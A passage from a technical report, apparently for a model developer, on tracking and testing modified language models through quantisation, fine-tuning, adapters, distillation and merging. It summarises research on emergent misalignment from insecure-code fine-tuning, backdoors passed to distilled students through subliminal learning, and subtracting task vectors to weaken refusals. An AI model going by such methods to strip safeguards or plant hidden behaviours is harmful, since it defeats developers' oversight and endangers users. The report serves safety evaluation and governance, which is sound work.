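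A developer's registry has more specific purposes, such as checking whether biology results carry over to a quantised copy. For that, agreement on biology questions is probably more informative than four broad scores. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that question-level measures suit narrow changes and that the developer can choose benchmarks for a particular field.

### Estimating the change from the modification

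Testing every version takes time, so the study's second approach is to look for proxies, meaning facts about a modification that predict how much behaviour will change. Candidates include money spent, compute, the amount and variety of data, and measures of the change's strength, such as the number of weights altered. Only measures of strength apply to quantisation.

No proxy has the same meaning for every method. The same amount of compute may change a model by a different amount with LoRA than with training all the weights. It is also much harder to add a skill than to remove one. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore think each common method needs its own experiments and propose a protocol for them:

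1. Choose the proxies for one method of modification.
2. Design experiments that vary them systematically.
3. Run the experiments on several models.
4. Measure how far each capability profile moves.
5. If the proxies predict the movement well enough, convert the threshold for profiles into one for the proxies.

Their example is to quantise GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B to 8, 6 and 4 bits and compare ADeLe profiles. These models are old and very small by frontier standards, and *A Systematic Evaluation of On-Device LLMs* (2025) found that larger models tolerate aggressive quantisation better than small ones. A threshold from this experiment might therefore not apply to Heron.

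Nobody seems to have published a full run of the protocol with ADeLe profiles. The closest is a set of 120 runs by Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, who tested five models on four benchmarks at six levels of precision. Instead of profiles, they compared the probabilities that the original and the copy gave to every possible next token, using total variation distance:

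TVD = ½ × the sum of |p(token) − q(token)| over all tokens.

A total variation distance (TVD) of 0.2 means that 20 percent of the probability would have to move to different tokens to turn one set of predictions into the other. TVD generally rose as the number of bits fell, but two ways of storing LLaMA-3.1-8B at about 4 bits gave TVDs of 0.055 and 0.221 on the same test, with nearly identical accuracy. A rule based on bits alone would treat these two copies as equally changed.

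A model quantised to 8 bits can perform worse than the same model quantised to 4. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B scored 95.3 percent at full precision, 92.1 percent at 4 bits and 65.1 percent at 8 bits. The paper attributes such differences to the model's design and the quantisation method. The developer would have to include the exact method in any proxy, as Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest.

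Proxies for fine-tuning have not been much more reliable. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) found that performance rose and then fell as the amount of training data increased. The number of altered weights is also misleading, because in one comparison the 1 percent of weights that changed most accounted for about 71 percent of the total relative change.

A more promising proxy is KL divergence, another measure of how far a model's predicted probabilities have moved. *RL's Razor* (2025) reported that KL divergence on the new task reliably predicted how much of its old skills a model would forget. In an experiment with a small image classifier, the results for different training methods fell on a single curve. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across several language models, methods and datasets, so KL divergence explained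 about 27 percent of the variation. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive relationship on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six results per comparison. Developers also can't measure KL divergence until they have trained the new version and run it.

*From Data to Behavior* (2026) tried to forecast unintended changes in a model's behaviour before training. In one test, its method predicted that the model would show a behaviour 23.2 percent of the time, but the rate after training was 63.4 percent. The method correctly predicted an increase, which simple searches of the training data did not, and for one model it took less than a fifth of the computing time that training took. It is useful as a warning, but a developer who relied on the predicted figure would badly underestimate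 the change.

These results support using proxies to decide which versions to test first, but not skipping the tests because a modification used little compute or data.

### Setting a threshold

Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for any of their measures, mainly because they regard choosing one as a policy decision. They also lacked data on how many modified models would count as new under each possible threshold, which a regulator would need to judge the burden.

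A company can still choose thresholds for its own purposes. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that each behaviour should have its own limit, depending on the measure and setting. In their imaginary example, a medical assistant correctly tells users to seek urgent help 85 percent of the time, then 90 percent after fine-tuning, then 20 percent after a prompt change. With a limit of 10 percentage points, only the last change counts as a shift. This approach could cover refusals and other propensities that capability profiles leave out. But it compares each version only with the previous one, so the developer would again need a fixed baseline to catch a series of small falls.

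*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes to a medical device, including retraining. Changes that follow the plan and meet its acceptance criteria need no new application. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered something similar for general-purpose models, in which the provider would predict how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change behaviour. They know of no technique that can do this and doubt that one will appear soon. The medical approach is easier because the company only has to set the tests and limits in advance, then check each new version against them.

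### Whether it matters who made the change

Pacchiardi and colleagues also argue that the same change in behaviour should lead to the same verdict, however the change arose. A company might modify a model internally and release the result, or a model might keep learning while people use it, perhaps on a private laptop.

Measuring behaviour is hard to reconcile with the Commission's test of who made the change, which the law firm CMS also describes in *General-purpose AI models*. Any sensible behavioural measure would give two identical files a distance of zero, whoever made them.

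A registry can avoid the conflict by recording legal status and behavioural similarity separately. But the disagreement is real, because Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote their study to inform the legal question. The study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

Ferrario (2026) draws a related distinction in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* between whether one system stays the same over time and whether two systems that exist at the same time are the same. Ferrario finds that the AI Act addresses the first question for high-risk systems by requiring a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but has no test of its own for the second. The second question arises when a developer runs a full-precision Heron alongside a quantised copy.

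### Testing whether two models give the same outputs

Sometimes the developer only needs to know whether a service is running the right weights. If the developer can read the weights file, it can verify them by comparing hashes. If a partner runs Heron on its own machines, the developer may see only the model's answers, which usually vary even when the prompt is the same.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) devised a test for whether two versions of a model behave differently in *Model Equality Testing*. In their main experiments, they collected about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts from both a trusted copy and the suspect version. They compared answers by counting the positions at which both had the same token. If answers from different sources are less alike than answers from the same source, the models probably differ. To check whether the gap could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle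 the answers between the two groups many times and count how often a gap as large as the real one appears.

With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the test typically detected quantised and watermarked models 77.4 percent of the time. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as coming from a model.) It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples, even when those examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 gave different outputs from Meta's published weights. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, only about one or two would be expected by chance.

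The error rates matter more when most copies are genuine. Suppose 1,000 services run Heron, 20 of them with altered weights. The test would flag about 15 of those 20, but also about 49 genuine copies, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged services would have altered weights. Retesting the flagged services with fresh answers would remove most of the false alarms.

*DiFR* (2025) describes another method, the rank-based uniformity test, which requires access to the trusted copy's probabilities. For each prompt, the tester takes one answer from the service and about 100 from the trusted copy, then ranks them all by the probability the trusted copy assigns them. If both run the same model, the service's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so if its answers cluster at one end across prompts, something has changed.

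These tests check whether two models are exactly the same, which is a stricter standard than most registry decisions require. They will detect trivial differences if given enough samples and miss important ones if given too few. The method of Gao and colleagues also estimates the distance between models, which is more useful here. Some of the services they checked were further from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have been.

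### Recovering lineage

A developer may also find a model file with no record of its origin. Lineage tests are meant to infer that origin from the model's weights or outputs.

Weights give the stronger evidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests whether two models were trained from separate random initial weights. It correctly identified every related pair among 21 public models (210 pairs). Its main test assumes a known kind of architecture and training method. A second version can handle changed architectures and deliberate disguise, but its error rate has no exact guarantee. Neither version is likely to link a distilled student to its teacher if the student began from its own random weights.

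Tests that use only outputs have higher error rates. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests whether two models' answers are more alike than those of unrelated models. On more than 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters, 90 to 95 percent of the provenance links the test reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the links that existed. Frontier models are far larger, so these rates may not apply to them.

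Even a correct link may not show which model came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) compares what several earlier methods recover:

| Method | What it needs | What it recovers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model Provenance Testing | Outputs | Whether two models are related, but not which is the parent |
| PhyloLM | Outputs | A family tree with no root and no model shown as another's parent |
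| MoTHer | Weights | A family tree with the direction of descent |

*LLM DNA* (2025) also builds a tree from how models behave, and the tree broadly matches the known history of the main model families, such as the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3. Recovering that history requires much coarser distinctions than telling one Heron checkpoint from the next.

Merged models are even harder to trace because they have more than one parent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that returns a set of likely relatives instead of a single best match. The tester chooses a confidence level, and the method rules out candidates one by one while keeping the probability that the set includes every true relative at or above that level. The set narrows the search, but an investigator still has to find out which models in it went into the merge.

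If a developer lost its lineage records for 1,000 derivatives and relied on their outputs to link each one to its parent, it would miss 100 to 200 of the links at the rates Nikolić and colleagues report.

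## Experiments on fine-tunes and adapters

A very small amount of training can change a model enough to matter. Researchers have altered a model's behavior with a few thousand examples and improved its math performance by adjusting only 13 parameters. But most fine-tunes seem to change little outside the task they were trained for, so a developer needs a way to identify the exceptions.

### Changes in conduct

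In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. They called this emergent misalignment. A control model trained on secure code did not show it. The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the rate of misaligned answers was 20 percent on eight questions picked afterwards for their interesting results, but only 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

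Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model with LoRA on 5,400 examples of insecure code, in 43 updates. They also trained a copy on secure code, to separate the effect of the insecure answers from that of fine-tuning in general. GPT-4o became misaligned again. They trained the open models twice, with different random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs, and three others did so in one. The two models that did so in both runs have more than 200 billion parameters, so the effect may be more common in frontier models than two in twelve.

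The misalignment also appeared late in DeepSeek-V3.1, which had learned at least 93 percent of the coding task after 8 updates, or about 1,000 examples, without becoming significantly more misaligned than the secure-code copy. Its alignment then fell sharply, so two checkpoints saved a few updates apart could behave very differently on questions outside programming. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate (which controls the size of each update) to 3 percent of the default removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the task performance. A lower learning rate doesn't reduce the compute per update.

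Training data more closely related to harm had a broader effect. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 scored worse on alignment, compared with 28 percent of the insecure-code runs. Some of this effect is the trained behaviour appearing in the test, since the alignment questions also concern people's safety.

The adapters that produce such changes can be tiny. LoRA keeps a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

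W′ = W + AB.

For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, an adapter of rank r has r × (d + k) trainable numbers. If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million weights, while a rank-32 adapter has 640,000 trainable numbers and a rank-1 adapter has 20,000.

Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter in 2025. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. They took 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. About 40 examples of good advice at first seemed to correct the model and even protect it against further bad training, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid correction largely disappeared and they could make the model misaligned again. A standard test of harmful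 requests showed no strong change, because the fine-tuned model mainly gave bad answers to innocent questions, so a developer that tested only refusals would probably have missed the problem.

The largest comparison across base models comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained 104 adapters, one for each combination of eight open models and 13 datasets, with the same settings throughout. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, on 3,202 test items, leaving out any item on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. For each behaviour they calculated

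shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before),

which is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the model now always misbehaves. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Controls trained on the same prompts with good answers stayed near zero.

Both extreme results need some caution. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and the adapter changed the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers, so the same settings may have had less effect on it. Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with model size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent misalignment.

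A short test can also miss the change entirely. Across the eight models, the fine-tunes on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the eight questions that most studies use, but shifted by 0.18 on discrimination.

### Changes in capability

To compare gains in capability, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much more original training would have achieved the same result. If a model trained with compute C performs as well after an enhancement as an unmodified model trained with C′, then

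compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C.

Their estimates for fine-tuning cover models from the early 2020s:

| What the fine-tuning taught | Share of original training compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using a web browser to answer questions (WebGPT) | About 0.01% | Over 13 on question answering |
| Using a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | About 0.1% | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and questions about time |
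| Following instructions (InstructGPT) | About 0.31% | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many other language tests |
| Science and mathematics, from carefully cleaned text | About 10% | About 5 on science tests; over 67 on mathematics tests |

The fine-tune with the largest share of compute in the table used about a thousand times the share of the one with the smallest, but its gain on science tests was smaller than the other's gain on question answering. These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues took the results from other papers, and several are lower bounds. A gain of 20 on one benchmark doesn't make a model 20 times better trained overall, as the instruction-following row shows.

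Work on reasoning has since produced larger changes. *s1* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips and nearly doubled the model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest for school students.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used much more compute. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company trained DeepSeek-V3-Base with reinforcement learning alone for about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips. The resulting model, R1-Zero, solved 77.9 percent of AIME 2024 problems on the first try, up from 15.6 percent. DeepSeek then used further stages to make the finished R1, whose gains over the released version of V3 were uneven. Its AIME score rose from 39.2 to 79.8 percent, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose only from 88.5 to 90.8, and its score for following instructions fell from 86.1 to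 83.3.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest change that would improve a model's reasoning. They used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers (26 bytes), which raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76 to 91 percent. Part of this gain may come from learning how to present an answer, because the paper also cites another team's tests in which the untrained model scored 88.2 percent. Training these 13 numbers raised the average score on six mathematics tests, most of them harder, from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, about two thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion weights.

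Training a small adapter can still take a lot of compute. Training on GSM8K required the full model to generate about 90,000 answers (7,500 problems, four answers each, three times over). The company therefore can't infer the training compute from the adapter's file size, and it can't infer how much the model changed from either figure.

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its staff fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to test how far deliberate misuse could go. The fine-tuned versions stayed below OpenAI's High level in both areas. This suggests that a weaker base model limits what fine-tuning can achieve, but the result can't be applied to the much stronger models of late 2026. Developers can use the same method to cover many derivatives at once, by assessing the most dangerous version they can make.

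### Fine-tuning compute as a share of the original

Most of these changes fall far below the one-third threshold. DeepSeek used the same type of chip to pre-train V3 and to train R1-Zero, so the chip-hours can be compared directly. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts pre-training at 2.664 million chip-hours, and R1-Zero took another 101,000, or 3.8 percent of that. Including the later stages of R1 raises the added training to 147,000 chip-hours, or 5.5 percent. The share of FLOP is probably lower, since chips usually run less efficiently while a model is generating text. An outsider doing the same kind of training on V3's public weights would have needed almost nine times as many chip-hours as R1-Zero took to reach one third of the pre-training figure.

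For s1, the hardware formula gives 16 chips × 1,560 seconds × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, assuming 50 percent utilisation. The base model has 32 billion parameters, and its developer reports training the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens. Together, these figures imply about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the original training. The fine-tune therefore used about 0.0004 percent of the original compute.

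The insecure-code fine-tune of DeepSeek-V3.1 used even less data. Even if its 5,400 examples averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total about 11 million tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion used to pre-train V3.

| Modification | Share of original training | How much more would reach one third |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, all stages | 5.5% | 6 times |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.8% | 9 times |
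| s1 | About 0.0004% | Over 90,000 times |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code | Under 0.0001% | Over 400,000 times |

Reinforcement learning may come to take up a larger share of training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that its best share of the total training budget rises from about 20 percent for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28 percent for one with 680 million. The EU compares a modification with the original training alone, so 28 percent of the total becomes 0.28 ÷ 0.72 ≈ 39 percent of the original. An outsider who did that much reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold. But these models are tiny, and the trend may not continue up to frontier size.

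Some companies already modify other developers' models heavily. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the coding company Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, continued its pre-training on a large dataset, mostly code, and then applied reinforcement learning. In a smaller trial on a Qwen model, Cursor found that the extra pre-training also improved later reinforcement learning results. Companies that want the best results from reinforcement learning therefore have a reason to do both, which will increase the total compute they use.

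A developer needs a common unit to add up such stages. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) converts the compute used for reinforcement learning into the number of ordinary training tokens that the same compute could have processed. A registry could use the same conversion.

### Does fine-tuning add anything new?

Many researchers think that fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model can already do. Pistillo and Villalobos cite studies in which it rarely changed a model's underlying capabilities. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most detailed evidence. It compares four pairs of models, each a base model and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained model's most likely token differed from the base's at only 1 to 4 percent of positions in an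 answer, and at those positions it was almost always among the base's five most likely tokens.

They then let the base model write answers but replaced its token wherever the trained model would have chosen a different one. This procedure necessarily reproduces the trained model's answers, so the accuracy matched exactly. The control is more informative, because random replacements at the same positions did no better than the base model alone and often did worse. The whole gain therefore seems to come from a few token choices at points of uncertainty.

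Akgül and colleagues also point to earlier research in which base models, given enough attempts, solved more problems than their trained versions. If so, the base models already had the ability, and training made them use it more reliably. That reliability matters a great deal for a long task in which every step has to work, though less to someone who can check answers and try again. At 90 percent reliability per step, a model completes a 50-step task about 0.5 percent of the time, while at 99 percent it succeeds about 60 percent of the time. A safety team would want to know about that change even if the model had learned nothing new.

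The same research gives another reason not to rely on compute. Akgül and colleagues devised a simpler method that trains the model only at the points where it is uncertain, and it matched or beat full reinforcement learning with about a thousandth of the compute. A developer that ignored fine-tunes below some compute threshold would soon miss some that improve the model just as much as those above it.

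The evidence that most fine-tunes affect only the task they were trained on is stronger. Controls trained on good answers barely changed in tests by Domingues and colleagues, and most open models stayed aligned even after training on insecure code. An ordinary fine-tune for contract law probably doesn't need the same scrutiny as a new model, but it still needs a quick check of its refusals, because even harmless data can weaken them.

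### What predicts a change that matters

The matched experiments give the best reason to consider a fine-tune's training data before its compute. An adapter trained on bad answers and its control used the same base, prompts and settings, and so roughly the same compute, but only the bad answers caused much harm. Ciaperoni and colleagues recommend such "placebo controls" to separate the effect of a particular change from the drift that any training causes. A developer could train a control for a few important fine-tunes, but training one for every fine-tune would be wasteful.

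A fine-tune's purpose is nearly as useful, and the developer knows it before training starts. A fine-tune meant to improve reasoning, hacking or laboratory work deserves a capability test even if it trains only 13 parameters, because it is intended to produce the change that a capability cutoff is meant to detect. If the purpose is to remove refusals or other safeguards, the developer should assume the risk has changed regardless of the test scores.

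A fine-tune's data and purpose can still be a poor guide to its behavior. Domingues and colleagues mention cases in which harmless-looking data, including aesthetic preferences, produced emergent misalignment. The base model also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict alignment scores after narrow fine-tuning from the model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) explains the effect of training on insecure code as an erosion of alignment the model already had. Consistent with this, Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it. A developer therefore can't assume that fine-tunes of a well-behaved base model will behave well too.

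### Recording adapters with their bases

Adapters need the same treatment as other fine-tunes, because they can change a model almost as much. In experiments by Akgül and colleagues, rank-32 adapters with under 0.5 percent of the base model's parameters matched the accuracy of fully fine-tuned models. Morris and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where training about 100,000 parameters gave an average of 54.6 percent on the six mathematics tests, against 55.2 for full fine-tuning. The gap was larger for Qwen2.5-7B-Math, at 55.0 against 59.5. Small adapters were also much less effective when the team trained them on worked examples instead of with reinforcement learning. Full fine-tuning still has an advantage in some cases, but it is too small to justify leaving adapters out of the registry.

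It is less obvious whether the entry should describe the adapter alone or the adapter together with its base. The formula W′ = W + AB shows why the adapter alone isn't enough: the same AB added to a different W gives a different model. The 13-number adapter is an extreme case. Its update to each matrix is

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ,

where training sets only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on. U, Σ and V come from a mathematical breakdown of the base's own weights, and the P matrices are random but fixed. On another base, the same 26 bytes would produce a different update as well as a different total.

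It is probably best to keep one record for each adapter file and another for each combination of adapter and base that somebody runs. The adapter's record would hold its hash, training data, purpose, settings and the exact base it was trained on. Test results would go in the combination's record. If Heron's developer has 40 adapters and three versions of the base, there are 120 possible pairs, but it needs only 40 combination records if each adapter runs on a single version. The serving software should block any pair without a record.

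Companies sometimes merge an adapter into its base model and save the result as an ordinary weights file. The new file has its own hash but should behave almost exactly like the base and adapter run together. Morris and colleagues merged their adapters throughout training so that standard software could run them, and found only a negligible difference in the outputs. If a quick comparison confirms this for a merged file, it can share the test results of the original pair.

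Updating the base model is riskier. After releasing a new version of Heron, the developer has to retest each adapter on the new weights, retrain it, or leave it on the old ones. The developer also has to watch for less obvious pairings of adapters and base models. For example, a contract-law adapter that passed every test on the released Heron could be loaded onto the helpful-only version, and the combined model would help with almost anything.

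## Experiments on distilled, merged and quantised models

A fine-tune begins as a copy of one parent's weights. A distilled model also has a teacher, but may share none of the teacher's weights, and a merge has at least two parents. A quantised copy has one parent and no new training, so people tend to assume that the original's test results still apply to it. This is often true for knowledge tests but less reliable for refusals.

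### What a student keeps of its teacher

The best-known distilled models are the six that DeepSeek published alongside R1 in 2025. The company fine-tuned open Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 sample answers, with no reinforcement learning. The table gives each model's score in percent, with its share of R1's score in brackets.

| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
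| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1, 671 billion parameters | 79.8 | 65.9 | 71.5 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 (88%) | 57.5 (87%) | 65.2 (91%) |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 (91%) | 57.2 (87%) | 62.1 (87%) |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 (87%) | 53.1 (81%) | 59.1 (83%) |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 (63%) | 39.6 (60%) | 49.0 (69%) |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 (70%) | 37.6 (57%) | 49.1 (69%) |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 (36%) | 16.9 (26%) | 33.8 (47%) |

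The 32-billion-parameter student has about a twentieth of R1's parameters but scored roughly nine tenths as high. The smallest student scored much lower, and its science score overstates its ability because guessing on a four-option test gives 25 percent. DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base with reinforcement learning alone. After more than 10,000 steps it scored 47.0 percent on AIME, against 72.6 percent for the distilled version, so training on the teacher's answers produced gains that reinforcement learning alone had not.

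These shares don't show how much of the ability the student already had. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) includes that baseline in its account of distilling Qwen3-8B into students with 4 billion, 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. It used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores every token. On three mathematics tests, the students ended with 92, 74 and 55 percent of the teacher's average score when all the models answered directly. When the models reasoned at length first, the teacher was much stronger and the shares were 76, 46 and 34 percent. But the largest student already scored 62 percent as high as the teacher before distillation.

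Most of the improvement came from problems that a student could already solve occasionally. At most an eighth came from problems it had never solved in 32 or 48 attempts. Many students also stopped finishing their reasoning. The smallest student went from finishing its reasoning in 58 percent of training answers to 11 percent within the first ten steps. A developer therefore can't work out a student's behaviour by scaling down its teacher's test results.

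### Subliminal learning

A student can also inherit traits that nobody meant to teach it, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the design. The experimenter gives a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats. The teacher then answers unrelated prompts, such as requests to continue a sequence of numbers. The experimenter removes any answer that refers to the trait, fine-tunes a student on the rest, and asks the student about its favourite animal. In the experiments by Cloud and colleagues, the student tended to share the teacher's preference, although it was fine-tuned only on numbers.

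The effect depended on the teacher and student having the same base model. In the simplest case, the teacher is the base model with a small change to its weights. A student that starts from the same base and learns to imitate the teacher, on any material, tends to move its weights in the teacher's direction. It therefore picks up other effects of that change. A model with different initial weights stores things differently, so training on the same numbers changes it in a different way. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a more specific account, in which the student mostly learns a single direction in the model's internal activity. Removing that direction from the teacher while it wrote its answers largely prevented the transfer.

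In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the shared-base condition on small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They trained many students on numbers generated by a teacher biased towards a particular animal, and compared them with controls trained on numbers from the unbiased base. The table shows how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did. The last column gives the median rise, among those students, in the probability of naming that animal.

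| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different initial weights and data | 37% | 2.5 points |
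| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transmission therefore doesn't require a shared base, though a shared base makes it much stronger when the student learns from number sequences. In on-policy distillation, the advantage of a shared base seemed to disappear. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of the 30 the outside teacher transmitted it more strongly than a teacher built from the student's own base. The on-policy result matters more in practice because developers increasingly use on-policy distillation in post-training.

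These are tiny models with harmless preferences, and some of the strongest Pythia results came after so much training that the student's general language ability suffered. A frontier model might behave differently. But students can inherit more than preferences this way. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which students inherited backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

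Testing a teacher model doesn't fully show what it will pass on to a student. Tang and colleagues taught two teachers the same preference, one from documents that stated it at the beginning and the other from documents that stated it at the end. The teachers were about equally biased, but the second passed on much more of the bias. An investigator may therefore need the teacher's training data as well as its test results.

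### Teacher, base or both

A registry should record a student under both its teacher and its own base. The base link shows where its weights came from, including any weakness in its safety training. The teacher link shows where its training data came from. If the developer later discovers a backdoor in Heron, it needs to find every student trained on Heron's answers, including those built on someone else's base. The registry should include the teacher link even if the answers were filtered for obvious problems, since the number sequences in these experiments had passed such a filter.

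A teacher model's influence can last through further training. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examined two Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and twelve models that other teams had made from those two. On both sets of test prompts, all fourteen were detectably more similar to R1 than the undistilled Qwen bases were. A record that listed only "Qwen" as the origin of the twelve models would omit a source that still affects their answers.

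The teacher link should also name an exact checkpoint. DeepSeek's students have "R1-Distill" in their names, but about 600,000 of their training samples came from a checkpoint partway through R1's training. Most of the other 200,000 came from work on the company's earlier V3 model. DeepSeek trained both R1 and the students on all of this data. The finished R1 is therefore more like a sibling of these models than their teacher, and a fault that entered R1 in its last stage of reinforcement learning would not have reached them through this data.

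These links are for tracing behaviour and don't determine a student model's legal status. The EU counts the compute used to generate private training text but not the compute used to train the teacher, and New York has dropped its distillation clause.

### How merging works

A common alternative to plain averaging is task arithmetic, which starts from the base that the parents share. It treats what each parent learned as a task vector, the difference between the parent's weights and the base's:

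ΔW₁ = W₁ − W₀ and ΔW₂ = W₂ − W₀.

The merge adds these changes back to the base:

merged weights = W₀ + λ × (ΔW₁ + ΔW₂),

where λ sets how strongly to apply them. Suppose Heron's developer merges its coding and contract-law fine-tunes with λ = 1. For three of the weights, the results might be:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heron base | 1.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Coding fine-tune | 1.4 | −0.5 | 1.8 |
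| Contract-law fine-tune | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Plain average | 1.2 | −0.2 | 2.1 |
| Task arithmetic | 1.4 | 0.1 | 2.2 |

Only the coding fine-tune changed the first weight, and only the contract-law fine-tune changed the second. Task arithmetic keeps both changes, while averaging halves them. The two fine-tunes moved the third weight in opposite directions, so the changes partly cancel under either method. More elaborate methods are designed to reduce such conflicts, for instance by dropping changes that are small or that differ in direction from the majority. A developer can also subtract a task vector to make a model forget something, and could use this to weaken a model's refusals without any training.

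### Whether merges gain abilities

In most experiments, merging models improves performance only slightly. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) found that merged models generally performed between their parents. For *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), Hitit, Girrbach and Akata collected 12 public fine-tunes of each of four open models and merged random selections of them with six methods. Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, reliably beat both the base and the best single fine-tune on 16 tests, and the average gain was usually under 1 percent.

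Merging also seems unable to create some abilities that joint training produces. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied adapters that read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it. They tested whether the adapters could recover a secret word that the other model had learned to hide. Two adapters, each trained on a different kind of question, found the word at most 9.5 percent of the time. A third, trained on both kinds, found it 23.7 percent of the time. No merge of the first two exceeded 12.6 percent.

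A merged model can be more dangerous than either parent without gaining any ability, if it combines one parent's knowledge of chemistry with the other's weak refusals. This risk remains even if merging causes fewer dangerous jumps in capability than further training, as a developer could reasonably expect.

### Whether merges keep their parents' safety training

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues found that popular merging methods passed on misalignment as well as expertise from the parent models.

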